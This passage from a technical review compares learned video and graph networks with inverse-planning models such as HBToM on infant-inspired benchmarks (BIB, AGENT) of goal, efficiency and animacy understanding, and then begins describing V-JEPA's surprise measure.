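The network's average surprise was almost the same for both agents, so the inefficient-agent score of 29.5% does not show a strong expectation in the wrong direction. A small but consistent difference is enough to produce a score this low. Hein and Diepold think the network was slightly less certain about inefficient agents because its training included none. The network therefore expected efficiency from both agents, as infants seem to.

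### What the transformer got wrong

The network's predicted frames show that some of its correct answers rested on poor predictions. In the instrumental task, it usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, before the agent touched it. In 47% of cases, it predicted the key's position as at least a possible first step, although the key was usually far away. In the training episodes, the key is always right next to the agent, so the agent collects it on its first step. The network also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish towards the end of the video, even when nobody used the key. It had apparently learned when these events happen in training rather than what causes them.

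In the multi-agent task, the network redrew the new agent as the familiar one in 27.9% of cases, which helps to explain why it scored at chance there despite doing well on the preference task. In the training episodes with several agents, each new agent goes to the same object as the one before, so these episodes give no evidence that preferences belong to individuals. The network may have learned that whatever moves will go to the object visited before. That rule would predict the familiar agent's choice after a swap, but it would make choosing the other object just as surprising for a new agent as for the familiar one.

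Even in the inaccessible-goal task, the network's predictions were less certain than its accuracy of 89.8% suggests. Hein and Diepold measured the entropy of the probabilities it assigned across the grid on the last frame, where higher entropy means less certainty. The entropy was 1.10 when walls enclosed the preferred object and 1.47 when both objects were within reach, compared with 0.58 in training episodes with a single object. The network's prediction of the agent's destination therefore seems to have remained somewhat uncertain even when only one object was accessible.

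The network's accuracy also depends on whether it is scored by mean or maximum error. *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*, Hein and Diepold's earlier report on the same network, gives separate scores for each instrumental test. On the blocking-barrier test, where the barrier blocks the object in only one of the two videos, accuracy is 82.1% by mean error and 64.2% by maximum error. Bortoletto and colleagues' network scores 99.4% on that test by mean error and 83.5% by maximum error, but on the multi-agent test it scores 63.6% by mean error and 74.9% by maximum error. Comparing one network's mean-error score with another's maximum-error score can therefore be misleading.

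Neither measure shows what caused the network's prediction error. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests of video models' physical expectations. When researchers pool errors over a whole scene or a long stretch of video, they can't easily tell whether the violation or something else caused them. The paper proposes marking where and when the evidence of a violation is visible, and measuring the error only there. In a preference test, this might mean scoring only the steps at which the agent commits to one of the objects.

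### A description of the scene instead of a picture

Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE (Intuitive Reasoning Network), takes its input from files that accompany BIB's videos and list everything in the scene. For each frame, a program turns this list into a graph whose nodes are the entities and whose links represent spatial relations, such as one entity being above or next to another. Each node has a position, colour, shape and type, and one of the types is "agent".

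IRENE therefore doesn't need to learn which part of a scene is the agent. This makes it a poor test of whether a network can acquire the concept of an agent on its own, but a useful test of what else might be missing. If a network fails even when it is given the identity and location of everything in a scene, the failure can't come from errors in identifying or locating objects.

A graph neural network processes each frame by passing information along the links, so that each node's description comes to reflect its surroundings. IRENE averages the descriptions of all the nodes to get a single description h of the frame. A transformer then combines the frames of each familiarization trial with the agent's movements to produce a summary of the trial, and IRENE averages the eight summaries:

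c = (summary₁ + summary₂ + … + summary₈) / 8

Finally, it predicts the agent's next position from this average and the current test frame:

next position = ρ(c, h)

Here ρ is a small network. The prediction network has no other access to the familiarization trials, much as ToMnet's prediction network had only the character embedding.

Measured by maximum prediction error, IRENE scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task, 85.7% on the irrational-agent task and 83.5% on the blocking-barrier test. These were the highest scores of any learned network at the time. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can link preferences to particular agents. But it scored only 48.5% on the preference task. If a network doesn't predict that the familiar agent will keep its preference, there is no obvious reason for its prediction error to rise when that agent abandons it.

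An experiment by Bortoletto and colleagues makes it more likely that IRENE relies on a shortcut. They trained a version whose directional links joined only neighbouring entities. This often left the agent's node unconnected, so the network had little information about distant objects and walls. Its multi-agent score still rose to 98.0% and its irrational-agent score to 99.4%. But its accuracy fell to 31.8% on efficient paths that test whether the agent repeats a familiar detour, which means it usually gave the efficient path a higher surprise score than the needless detour. Yet it distinguished efficient agents from inefficient ones almost perfectly, so it must have been responding to some other difference between the videos. Bortoletto and colleagues do not identify that difference, and the full network may use it too.

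### Which training episodes mattered

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of BIB's four kinds of training episode. The table shows some of the results as pairwise accuracy by maximum error, in percent. In the instrumental test labelled "barrier harmless", the barrier is out of the way in both videos, and in the one labelled "barrier blocks", it blocks the object in one of them.

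| Training episodes | Preference | Multi-agent | Efficient path (familiar path) | Barrier harmless | Barrier blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds | 48.5 | 74.9 | 98.1 | 52.4 | 83.5 |
| All except key and barrier | 49.0 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 63.6 |
| Preference and several agents | 47.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 90.6 | 58.0 |
| Single object and several agents | 48.0 | 50.3 | 97.9 | 94.2 | 71.6 |
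| Preference only | 48.5 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 73.6 | 62.7 |
| Several agents only | 46.5 | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.7 | 49.8 |
| Key and barrier only | 49.5 | 51.3 | 89.5 | 52.1 | 84.4 |

IRENE did not learn to expect agents to pursue objects from any of the fifteen combinations of training episodes. Its preference score stayed between 46.5% and 49.9%, even when it trained only on agents that consistently chose one of two objects. The video transformer learned this expectation from the same episodes, so IRENE's failure is probably due to its design.

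The efficiency expectation was much easier to learn. IRENE scored 97.3% on the familiar-path test after training only on episodes with several agents, where each agent starts right beside the only object and hardly moves. A network can learn little about detours from such episodes, but it can learn that shapes head for objects, and this shortcut seems to be enough for a high score.

Training on the key-and-barrier episodes raised scores on one barrier test and lowered them on the other. With every training combination that included these episodes, IRENE scored at least 82.6% when the barrier blocked the object in one video, but close to chance when it was harmless in both. Without them, IRENE usually scored above 90% on the harmless-barrier test and much lower on the blocking-barrier test. A network that had learned what the barrier does would score well on both. IRENE may instead have learned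 that a barrier anywhere on the screen makes a trip to the key more likely. This rule would help with the blocking-barrier test if some of the unexpected videos have no barrier, as Gandhi and colleagues' description suggests.

The multi-agent results are harder to explain. IRENE did well after training on the preference and several-agents episodes together, but not on either kind alone. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that IRENE learns how agents move from the preference episodes. But agents travel much farther in the single-object episodes, and combining those with the several-agents episodes gave only 50.3%. Adding the key-and-barrier episodes to the successful pair also lowered the score, to 51.4%, but adding the single-object episodes as well brought it back up to 74.9%. If IRENE had learned that preferences belong to individuals, one would not expect unrelated training to remove that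 knowledge and then restore it.

### Five networks compared

The next table gives every network's accuracy by maximum error, in percent.

| Test | Video transformer | IRENE | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 80.8 | 48.5 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 74.9 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
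| Efficient path: familiar path repeated | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficient path: equal durations | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Irrational agent | 34.1 | 85.7 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 91.9 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks the object in one video | 64.2 | 83.5 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

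If the efficient-path and instrumental tests each count as one task, the video transformer and IRENE both average about 75% across the five tasks, compared with 62% to 68% for the baselines. The transformer does well on the preference and harmless-barrier tests, where IRENE is close to chance, but IRENE does better on the multi-agent, irrational-agent and blocking-barrier tests.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks have all learned a single concept of an agent to different degrees. An observer with such a concept who knows which object an agent wants should expect the agent to pursue it after a swap, and should be surprised if the agent abandons it but not if a different agent chooses another object. The networks' scores on these tests don't improve together. Their designs seem to have helped them learn separate regularities, some of which have little to do with goals.

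Uneven results don't by themselves rule out a concept of agents, because the infants' results were uneven too. The infants clearly showed only two expectations on these videos, that agents pursue objects and that they take efficient paths. Of the five networks, only the video transformer shows both. Judged by its answers alone, it is the most infant-like, and it learned both expectations by predicting what comes next. Its success with objects is still weaker evidence than the infants', because everything that moved in its training videos was an agent, so it might also expect a rolling ball to pursue an object.

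### Tests with more than one kind of mover

The 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues on agency, affiliation, belief and intention tests this possibility. It has eight tests of 1,000 episodes each and twelve kinds of training episode, all in the same style as BIB. Some training episodes show objects that move only when a rotating spinner hits them, so a network could learn from them that some moving things are not agents.

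Li and colleagues trained a transformer on these episodes together with BIB's. The transformer predicts the pixels of the next frame from the earlier frames of the test trial and one random familiarization trial. It receives no positions or types, and it has no component dedicated to summarizing the agent. It is therefore the closest to a generic predictor of the learned networks tested on BIB, although its training data are still animations designed to teach about agents.

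Li and colleagues' network scored 73.7% on BIB's preference task, lower than the video transformer, though they do not say whether they used mean or maximum error. The result shows that a network can learn to predict that an agent will approach the same object rather than the same place, without being given the agent's location.

Both transformers also compare the test scene directly with scenes from familiarization, which may explain their success. The three baselines and IRENE, which all failed the preference test, compress familiarization into a fixed summary before combining it with the test scene. A summary could easily record that an agent prefers red, but BIB's training seldom rewards a network for storing this. Wentworth and Lorell expected a bottleneck to encourage predictors to represent the hidden variable that matters, but here the networks without this bottleneck did better.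 The networks differ in many other ways, however, and Li and colleagues' had extra training data, so only a controlled comparison could confirm this explanation.

The transformer did much worse on most of the new tests. In the table, the expected outcome is the one Li and colleagues chose based on research with infants.

| Test | Expected outcome | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal: agent | A shape that starts moving by itself goes to the same object after a swap | 40.8% |
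| Goal: object | A shape set moving by the spinner goes to the same place after a swap | 53.5% |
| True belief | An agent that saw its goal moved to another room looks in the new room | 97.5% |
| False belief | An agent that missed the move looks in the old room | 2.4% |
| Helping | An agent approaches one that helped it, not a bystander | 60.7% |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander, not one that hindered it | 58.3% |
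| Approach: social | An agent copies the movements of another that it approached earlier | 38.6% |
| Approach: instrumental | As above, but the movement may also be a way of reaching an object | 50.2% |

The first two tests are a version of Woodward's comparison between hands and mechanical claws. During familiarization, the observer sees whether the shape moves by itself or only after the spinner hits it. At test, a grey square hides how the movement starts, so the observer has to remember whether the shape is an agent or an object. The network predicted a return to the old place better in 59.2% of the agent pairs and 53.5% of the object pairs. If anything, it favored the old place more for agents than for objects, which is the reverse of what infants do.

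Like BIB, the new test swaps two objects after eight consistent trials, but this time the network did not predict that the shape would follow the object. This weakens the case that its 73.7% on BIB reflects a concept of agents. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The spinner and the grey square may have disrupted its predictions, but infants apply their expectations to hands, boxes and animated shapes, so an expectation that depends so heavily on the display is not the same kind.

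In the belief tests, the network almost always predicted that the agent would go where the goal was, whether or not the agent had seen the goal move. This prediction is nearly always right when the agent's belief is true and wrong when it is false, so the 97.5% score on true beliefs is not evidence that the network tracks beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that the network may not even have learned that the grey walls block an agent's view.

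Its scores on helping and hindering, by contrast, may understate what it learned. In one hindering episode, it correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander, but showed the agent arriving at the wrong corner. Agents in the corresponding training episodes always start near the top of the grid, and the network seems to have copied their direction of approach. A surprise score based on pixels penalizes this mistake even when the network predicts the right destination.

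The network also made the video transformer's mistake with barriers. It scored 21.4% on BIB's blocking-barrier test because it predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think the network had learned roughly how many frames pass before a barrier fades. In the test the agent has farther to travel, so the network predicts the fading too early.

More recent work appears to use material other than the BIB videos. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, cite the video transformer and IRENE as earlier attempts at BIB, but built their own version of Woodward's test from icons of people, animals and inanimate things. *SVBench* (2025) draws on developmental research to test the social reasoning of models that generate video. So the networks trained on BIB to date don't show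 how a much larger predictor would do with the same animations.

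## Learned prediction compared with built-in concepts of goal and animacy

No network trained on BIB does well on all of its tests, but HBToM, a program that never trained on the videos, does. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues describe it in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It ranks at least 96% of the video pairs correctly in each of BIB's five tasks. Its programmers built in a definition of an agent as something that prefers some objects to others and takes more or less efficient paths to them, so HBToM only has to infer what a particular agent prefers and how efficient it is.

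A program with a built-in concept of goal or animacy usually gets other help too, so researchers can't tell which of the two made the difference when they compare it with a network that has neither. Such a comparison therefore doesn't establish that a learner needs the concept from the start. The same problem arises when researchers label the agents for one network and not for another.

### How HBToM works

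Inverse planning infers an agent's goal by finding one that would make its actions a sensible plan. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces the method to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009 onwards. HBToM extends it by estimating each agent's preferences and efficiency and carrying these estimates from one trial to the next.

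An agent's preferences are a list of probabilities, one for each object it might choose. HBToM starts with a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible list as equally likely. With a red and a blue object, this leads to a simple rule for predicting the next choice:

P(next goal is red) = (red choices so far + 1) / (all choices so far + 2)

Before the first trial, HBToM gives a probability of 0.5 that the agent will choose red. After eight choices of red, the probability is 0.9. Blue keeps the remaining 0.1 because a less consistent agent could have made the same choices. An agent that chooses red 85% of the time would pick it eight times in a row in about a quarter of cases. HBToM keeps separate estimates for each agent, so the probability for a new agent starts at 0.5 again. If walls enclose the red object, HBToM removes it from the options and rescales what remains, which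 raises the probability of blue from 0.1 to 1.

HBToM then predicts how the agent will move. For each possible step *a* from a position *s*, it finds the cheapest route to the goal that begins with that step. The value Q(s, a) is minus the cost of this route, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2. If the agent is five steps from the red object, a step towards it has a value of −5. A step directly away has a value of −7, because the agent then needs six more steps to get there. HBToM turns these values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule:

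P(a | s, goal) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the steps the agent could take, and β is the agent's efficiency. If one step's value is 2 lower than another's, the agent is exp(−2β) times as likely to take it. This factor is 0.82 if β is 0.1, 0.14 if β is 1 and 0.002 if β is 3. An agent with β = 0.1 therefore moves almost at random, while one with β = 3 hardly ever takes the worse step.

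HBToM uses only five values of β, between 0.2 and 0.8, for which these odds range from 0.67 to 0.20. A single step is weak evidence of how efficient an agent is, but the evidence accumulates over steps. If the agent could only step towards its goal or directly away from it, ten steps towards it would favour β = 0.8 over β = 0.2 by about 27 to 1. A step away would then divide that ratio by 2.4.

### From inference to surprise

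HBToM applies Bayes' rule after every step of the test trial, updating the probabilities of the agent's possible goals and efficiencies. It derives three measures of surprise from this:

- how far the probabilities of the possible goals move from where they stood at the start of the trial
- how far the probabilities of the possible efficiencies move
- how improbable the agent's movement is under the whole model, whatever its goal and efficiency

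The first measure explains most of what happens in the tests with two objects. If the agent's path eventually leaves no doubt about its goal, the probability of that goal rises to 1, and the measure is the size of the rise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues convert this into a plausibility between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. With the settings they chose, and with the sign that makes surprising trials less plausible, it is

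plausibility = 1 / (1 + exp(11.81 × shift − 5.96))

The table applies this formula after eight trials in which the familiar agent chose red.

| Test trial | Initial probability of the chosen object | Shift | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar agent goes to red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| New agent goes to blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Familiar agent goes to blue | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Familiar agent goes to blue because walls enclose red | 1 | 0 | Over 0.99 |

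With these values, HBToM gives the designers' answers to the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tests. The second measure covers the irrational-agent test. After eight needless detours, HBToM already assigns the agent a low efficiency, so another detour changes that estimate little, whereas the same detour by a previously efficient agent changes it a lot. HBToM multiplies the three plausibilities together, so a trial that is very surprising by any one measure is surprising overall.

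### What HBToM was given

For each test, the next table compares HBToM's pairwise accuracy, in percent, with the best maximum-error score among the five learned networks.

| Test | HBToM | Best learned network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| Efficient path: familiar path repeated | 94.9 | 99.2 |
| Efficient path: equal durations | 97.2 | 100.0 |
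| Irrational agent | 96.6 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks the object in one video | 99.7 | 83.5 |

HBToM's advantage is largest where an observer needs to know what an agent has done before or what the key is for. On efficient paths it does slightly worse than the best networks, perhaps because it rounds the agents' continuous movements to a grid. Evidently, a model can score high there without a built-in concept of efficiency.

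HBToM works from files that list every agent, object and wall and their positions, rather than from the videos. Its programmers also wrote down the rules of BIB's world, such as that a key removes a barrier, and smoothed zigzag movements into diagonals. Clean input alone doesn't explain HBToM's success, because Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, also worked from such files and scored only 48.5% on the preference test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report similar results from a variant that first converted three-dimensional scenes into such descriptions.

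A second objection is that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the logistic functions on 220 synthetic episodes that resembled BIB's test episodes and included implausible outcomes, which were absent from the networks' training data. But they tuned only four numbers and set two more by hand. In the preference test, the expected outcome produces a shift of 0.1 and the unexpected one a shift of 0.9, so almost any sensible settings would rank the pair correctly. The settings could matter more where the three measures disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to test each measure on its own, which would help show how much combining them contributes.

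HBToM gets much more help from its list of possible goals, which contains objects but no places. The programmers have in effect set the prior odds of objects over places to infinity, so HBToM only has to infer which object the agent wants.

HBToM also treats everything on its list of agents as an agent. It has no alternative description for things that merely move, like the "devices" in Orseau and colleagues' calculation, so it would attribute a preference to a rolling ball if its input listed the ball as an agent.

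### Generalizing to a new kind of scene

Perhaps learned networks could match inverse planning if they trained on scenes like those in the test. The AGENT benchmark, which Shu and colleagues released in 2021, examines this by controlling which kinds of scene a model has trained on. AGENT stands for Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint, uTility, and its three-dimensional animations cover four scenarios:

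| Scenario | What the observer has to infer |
| --- | --- |
| Goal preferences | Which object the agent wants, from its earlier choices |
| Action efficiency | That the agent will stop making a detour once nothing is in the way |
| Unobserved constraints | That an agent taking a roundabout path is probably avoiding an obstacle the observer can't see |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | Which object the agent values more, from how much effort it makes to reach each one |

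The last two scenarios go beyond BIB because the observer must use the agent's effort to infer something it can't see, either an obstacle or the value of an object. Shu and colleagues checked their expected and unexpected outcomes against surprise ratings from adults, not infants.

Shu and colleagues compared two models, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. BIPaCK does inverse planning with a built-in physics simulator. It infers which goals and costs would explain an agent's past behaviour, simulates what such an agent would do in the test scene, and compares the simulation with what happens. ToMnet-G adapts Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet by representing the scene as a graph of objects, and learns from examples how agents behave. Some of the benchmark's splits hold out whole scenarios, so a model might be trained on preferences and trade-offs but tested on hidden obstacles.

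BIPaCK generalized better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from the results on AGENT and BIB that networks with few built-in assumptions often fail to generalize as people do, whereas inverse planners succeed with little or no training in the environments they were designed for. Gandhi and colleagues note that behavioural cloning does worse on BIB than on AGENT, and that such networks are known to perform poorly when the test differs systematically from the training.

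But holding out a scenario takes much more from ToMnet-G than from BIPaCK. People who knew about all four scenarios wrote BIPaCK's planner and physics simulator, which stay in place whichever scenarios the researchers leave out of training. For ToMnet-G, a missing scenario may be the only source of evidence that agents avoid obstacles an observer can't see. The splits therefore measure how well knowledge of planning carries over to new scenes, but ToMnet-G had to acquire that knowledge from the remaining scenes. Shu and colleagues allow for this difference when they conclude that a model must either acquire representations of how agents plan or have them built in.

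### The price of writing the concept down

An inverse planner needs a description of the world in which the agent is planning. Providing one is manageable for a grid with keys and walls, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more work as environments and goals become more realistic. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* describes current inverse planners as often intractable in real scenes, where simulating all the physics is infeasible.

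*AutoToM* (2025) reduces the work of modeling the agent by having the program propose a model and adjust it to the question at hand. The program chooses which mental variables to include, such as beliefs or goals. It still assumes that the agent acts rationally on those variables, so the central part of the concept remains built in.

Researchers have had a good reason to accept these drawbacks. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* says that inverse planners had matched human judgements of social interactions better than other models. But matching people's judgements doesn't establish that people reach them by inverse planning. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* compared brain responses with an inverse planner, SIMPLE, and with SocialGNN, a learned network that processes agents' positions,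 velocities and contacts without simulating their goals. Both models explained differences in brain responses that simple visual models missed, in regions associated with perceiving social scenes and in those associated with reasoning about minds. People may therefore use both kinds of computation.

### Two networks that differ by a label

HBToM and a video network differ in almost every way, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single concept. Treger and Ullman isolated animacy by training two networks that differ only in whether actors carry a label marking them as animate. They call the network with the labels "cognitive" and the one without them "naive".

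Each scene shows icons of two objects and an actor. The actor may be animate, such as a girl or a dog, or inanimate, such as a suitcase. A vision model turns each picture into a short description, for example "cake, bag, girl". A language model then uses the descriptions of three pictures to predict whether the actor will go left or right next. In the labelled version, the description says "animate girl". Treger and Ullman got similar results when they replaced the words with strings of zeros and ones, so the results didn't depend on what the language model had already learned about girls and suitcases.

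Within each sequence, the actor goes to one object and the two objects then swap places. By the rule that Treger and Ullman built into the data, animate actors follow the object and inanimate ones return to the same place. The correct answer therefore depends on two facts:

| Where the actor went first | Animate actor's next move | Inanimate actor's next move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Right | Left |
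| Right | Left | Right |

A network given only the fact that the actor went left, or only the fact that the actor is animate, can't do better than the 50% accuracy of guessing.

With 320 training examples, the labelled network reached 100% accuracy within 100 passes through the data. The unlabelled network reached about 80% after 1,000 passes, and 87% with four times as many examples. The test used new objects but the same actors as in training.

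The gap was larger in a second experiment, where each sequence first showed how the actor behaved after one swap and then presented it with two new objects. A network could succeed by predicting that the actor would do the same kind of thing again. After training on 640 examples, the unlabelled network scored 58%. Another round of training on the same task raised its score to 75%, but only to 65% when that round used new actors. When Treger and Ullman moved the objects from the top of the picture to the bottom, it scored 68% with familiar actors and about 63% with new ones after further training. The labelled network scored at or near 100% in all of these conditions.

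### What the label gives away

The label is arbitrary to the network. *From Infants to AI* (Treger and Ullman, 2025), the first version of this work, compares it to marking actors as "goo" or "not goo". The network still has to discover that "goo" actors follow objects. But someone has already sorted the actors into the two groups that determine the answer, and this sorting is much of what acquiring a concept of animacy would involve.

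The unlabelled network has to work out the groups using only the correct answers, "left" or "right". The first experiment tested it on familiar actors, so it could have memorized which ones change sides, like the girl, and which don't, like the suitcase. Its 87% is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anything about animacy. The labelled network's success with new actors is also weak evidence, because the researchers did the generalizing for it by giving a new actor, such as a dog, a label that puts it in the same group as the girl.

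Treger and Ullman address part of this in a third experiment, where the input to both networks includes the source of the groups. Two extra pictures at the start show whether the actor changes position by itself. This is a natural cue to choose, since in an experiment they cite, 5-month-olds who saw a box start moving on its own afterwards expected it to keep pursuing the same object.

The "cognitive" network first learned to classify actors by this cue, which took 320 examples and 20 passes, and then used the classification in the prediction task. The other network received all seven pictures at once and learned only from the final answers. Its accuracy was about 60% with 640 examples, the smallest data set, 74% with 1,280, and 85% with the largest. The "cognitive" network was nearly perfect with 640 examples of the prediction task, or 960 examples including those used to learn the cue.

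Learning in two stages clearly reduced the amount of data needed, but the first stage still needed labels for what counted as animate, and someone had to decide that self-propelled motion should be learned first. The unlabelled network's error fell from 40% to 15% as the data grew, and nothing suggests that it had reached its limit. The exact curve is only a rough guide, because *From Infants to AI* reports different results for the same kind of network. There, it was at chance with 1,280 examples, reached about 60% accuracy with twice that number and 88% with the largest data set. In both versions, more data brought a large improvement.

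### A label for the goal

In the fourth experiment, every actor is animate and has one favourite object. Each picture shows an actor with its favourite and a distractor, and the network predicts which way the actor will go. Each actor appears ten times in training with different distractors. One network receives the goal as part of the description ("girl with goal cake"), while the other has to learn each actor's favourite from the examples.

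The network with the goal label reached perfect accuracy after about 20 passes, and the network without it reached about 82% after 100. Treger and Ullman then introduced new actors with new goals. The labelled network started at its previous level, which they describe as full transfer. The unlabelled network started at chance, learned faster than the first time, and again reached about 82%. They take this as evidence that the unlabelled network transfers knowledge poorly.

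That conclusion doesn't follow from the two networks' starting points. A picture of an unfamiliar dog between a shoe and a ball doesn't show which one the dog prefers. Even an observer who understood goals perfectly would start at 50%, as HBToM does with a new agent. The labelled network avoids starting at 50% only because its input names the dog's goal, so it has to find the named object and predict that side.

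The fair measure of transfer is how quickly the unlabelled network learned the new actors' preferences, and by that measure it improved. It may have learned from the first set of actors that each actor has a lasting favourite, which is a small part of the concept of a goal. It may also have learned something less specific, such as how the descriptions are laid out. A control in which the first set of actors chose at random would help distinguish these explanations.

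### Labels that disappear at test time

A fairer comparison would use labels during training but withhold them at test, so that both networks predict from the same information. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with simulated pedestrians in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Each pedestrian has stable preferences among 24 destinations and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. A network sees some of a pedestrian's past routes and part of the current one, and predicts the pedestrian's destination.

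Three of their networks process the same routes. The first is trained only to predict destinations. The second is also trained to predict the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, but does not have to use them when it predicts the destination. The third must use its estimates of these preferences and beliefs, because they are its only source of information about the past routes, though it still has direct access to the current route. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each network's top prediction was correct, for combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. The last row shows the result for an inverse planner with an accurate model of how the pedestrians move.

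| Predictor | Half the route, familiar pedestrians | Half the route, new pedestrians | Whole route, familiar pedestrians | Whole route, new pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 26.3 | 28.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| Labels | 28.5 | 28.8 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Labels that the prediction must use | 34.4 | 38.0 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
| Inverse planner | 34.0 | 39.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |

Labels alone added 0.5 to 3 points, and making the network use them added another 6 to 11. Teaching a network to identify what an agent wants is therefore not enough to make it use that knowledge well, at least with 2,040 training episodes. Doering and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a network with an equally narrow bottleneck but no labels, so they don't show whether such a network would learn to represent preferences without them.

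The inverse planner outperforms the networks on whole routes mainly because they process the routes differently, rather than because the planner understands goals. A whole route includes the destination, but the networks average over every position, which reduces the influence of the last one. The planner scores each destination against every step, using the same rule that the simulation uses to generate paths. When only half the route is given, predictions depend more on the pedestrian's preferences, and the best network is about as good as the planner.

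Removing the part of the third network that represents beliefs changed its accuracy on the standard tests by less than one point, while removing the part that represents preferences reduced it substantially. The explicit representation also let Doering and colleagues change a pedestrian's estimated preferences directly, which an ordinary network does not allow. When they substituted a different preference, such as one for food, the predicted probability of destinations of that kind rose by 0.34 on average.

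### Useful concepts and learnable ones

All these comparisons show that a concept of agents is useful. A predictor that has one, or receives the concept's main variable as a label, needs less data and copes better with new situations. But even a large advantage doesn't show whether a predictor can acquire the concept without help.

The advantage of a built-in concept of animacy could even be a reason to expect a network to learn it. If knowing which actors are animate raises accuracy from 80% to 100%, a network trained on prediction can reduce its error by learning which ones are. Treger and Ullman explain the gap by arguing that a complex task becomes easier when it is split into simpler ones. That concerns how hard the concept is to learn and doesn't imply that a network can't learn it. In *From Infants to AI*, they also allow that more data and training might overcome the shortcomings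 of current models.

For some tasks, though, a useful intermediate step is practically impossible to discover. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, study one in which a network sees a string of bits and must say whether an unknown half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. They prove that a simple recurrent network can learn the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string if it is given labels for the intermediate results (odd or even for two of the relevant bits, then for four, and so on). Without these labels, training by gradual improvement is exponentially slower. They also prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that such labels can make some tasks learnable that no efficient algorithm could otherwise learn.

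Treger and Ullman's first task has a small version of this structure, because the answer depends on a combination of two facts that are useless separately. But the odd-or-even task is so hard because a network that has identified all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than chance. Partial progress does help with animacy, since a network that has learned only that the girl changes sides already makes better predictions about her and can learn about the dog later. This may be why the unlabelled network improved steadily with more data instead of staying at chance.

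The network could still memorize a long list of icons instead of learning a concept. A test could show it a suitcase that starts moving by itself, after training in which suitcases never did. A network that had memorized the icons would predict that the suitcase would return to the same place, while one that had learned what self-propelled motion implies would predict that it would follow the object, as the 5-month-olds expected the box to do.

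## Video predictors trained on ordinary footage

Treger and Ullman trained a network without animacy labels, but every training scene still contained one actor choosing between two objects. Ordinary footage isn't arranged this way, so a network trained on it would have to pick out the things that pursue goals from everything else in the videos. Researchers have given several such networks tests modelled on infant experiments, but these tests concern physical objects, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen or passes through a wall. No published study appears to have run V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE or a video generator on BIB or AGENT, or measured their surprise in any other infant-style test of goals or efficiency.

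Therefore, nobody has done the most direct test of whether prediction alone produces infants' expectations about agents. The results with physical objects are still useful because they reveal problems that a test with agents would also face.

### How V-JEPA works

V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a network developed at Meta, learns by filling in missing parts of videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how it trains:

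1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into 1,568 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and lasts two frames.
2. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip.
3. An encoder turns the visible patches into representations, which are lists of numbers.
4. A predictor uses these to predict the representations of the hidden patches.
5. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights.

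The training error is the total absolute difference between the predicted and correct representations. Because V-JEPA never has to reproduce pixels, its encoder can leave out unpredictable details such as swaying leaves. However, the encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same representation. The slowly changing second encoder helps prevent this.

To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues show V-JEPA the first C frames of a short window and have it predict the representations of the next M frames:

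S_t = ‖predicted representations − actual representations‖₁

They then move the window forward by two frames and repeat the calculation. The surprise score for the video is either the mean or the maximum of these errors. The mean worked better for comparing two closely matched videos, and the maximum for judging a single video.

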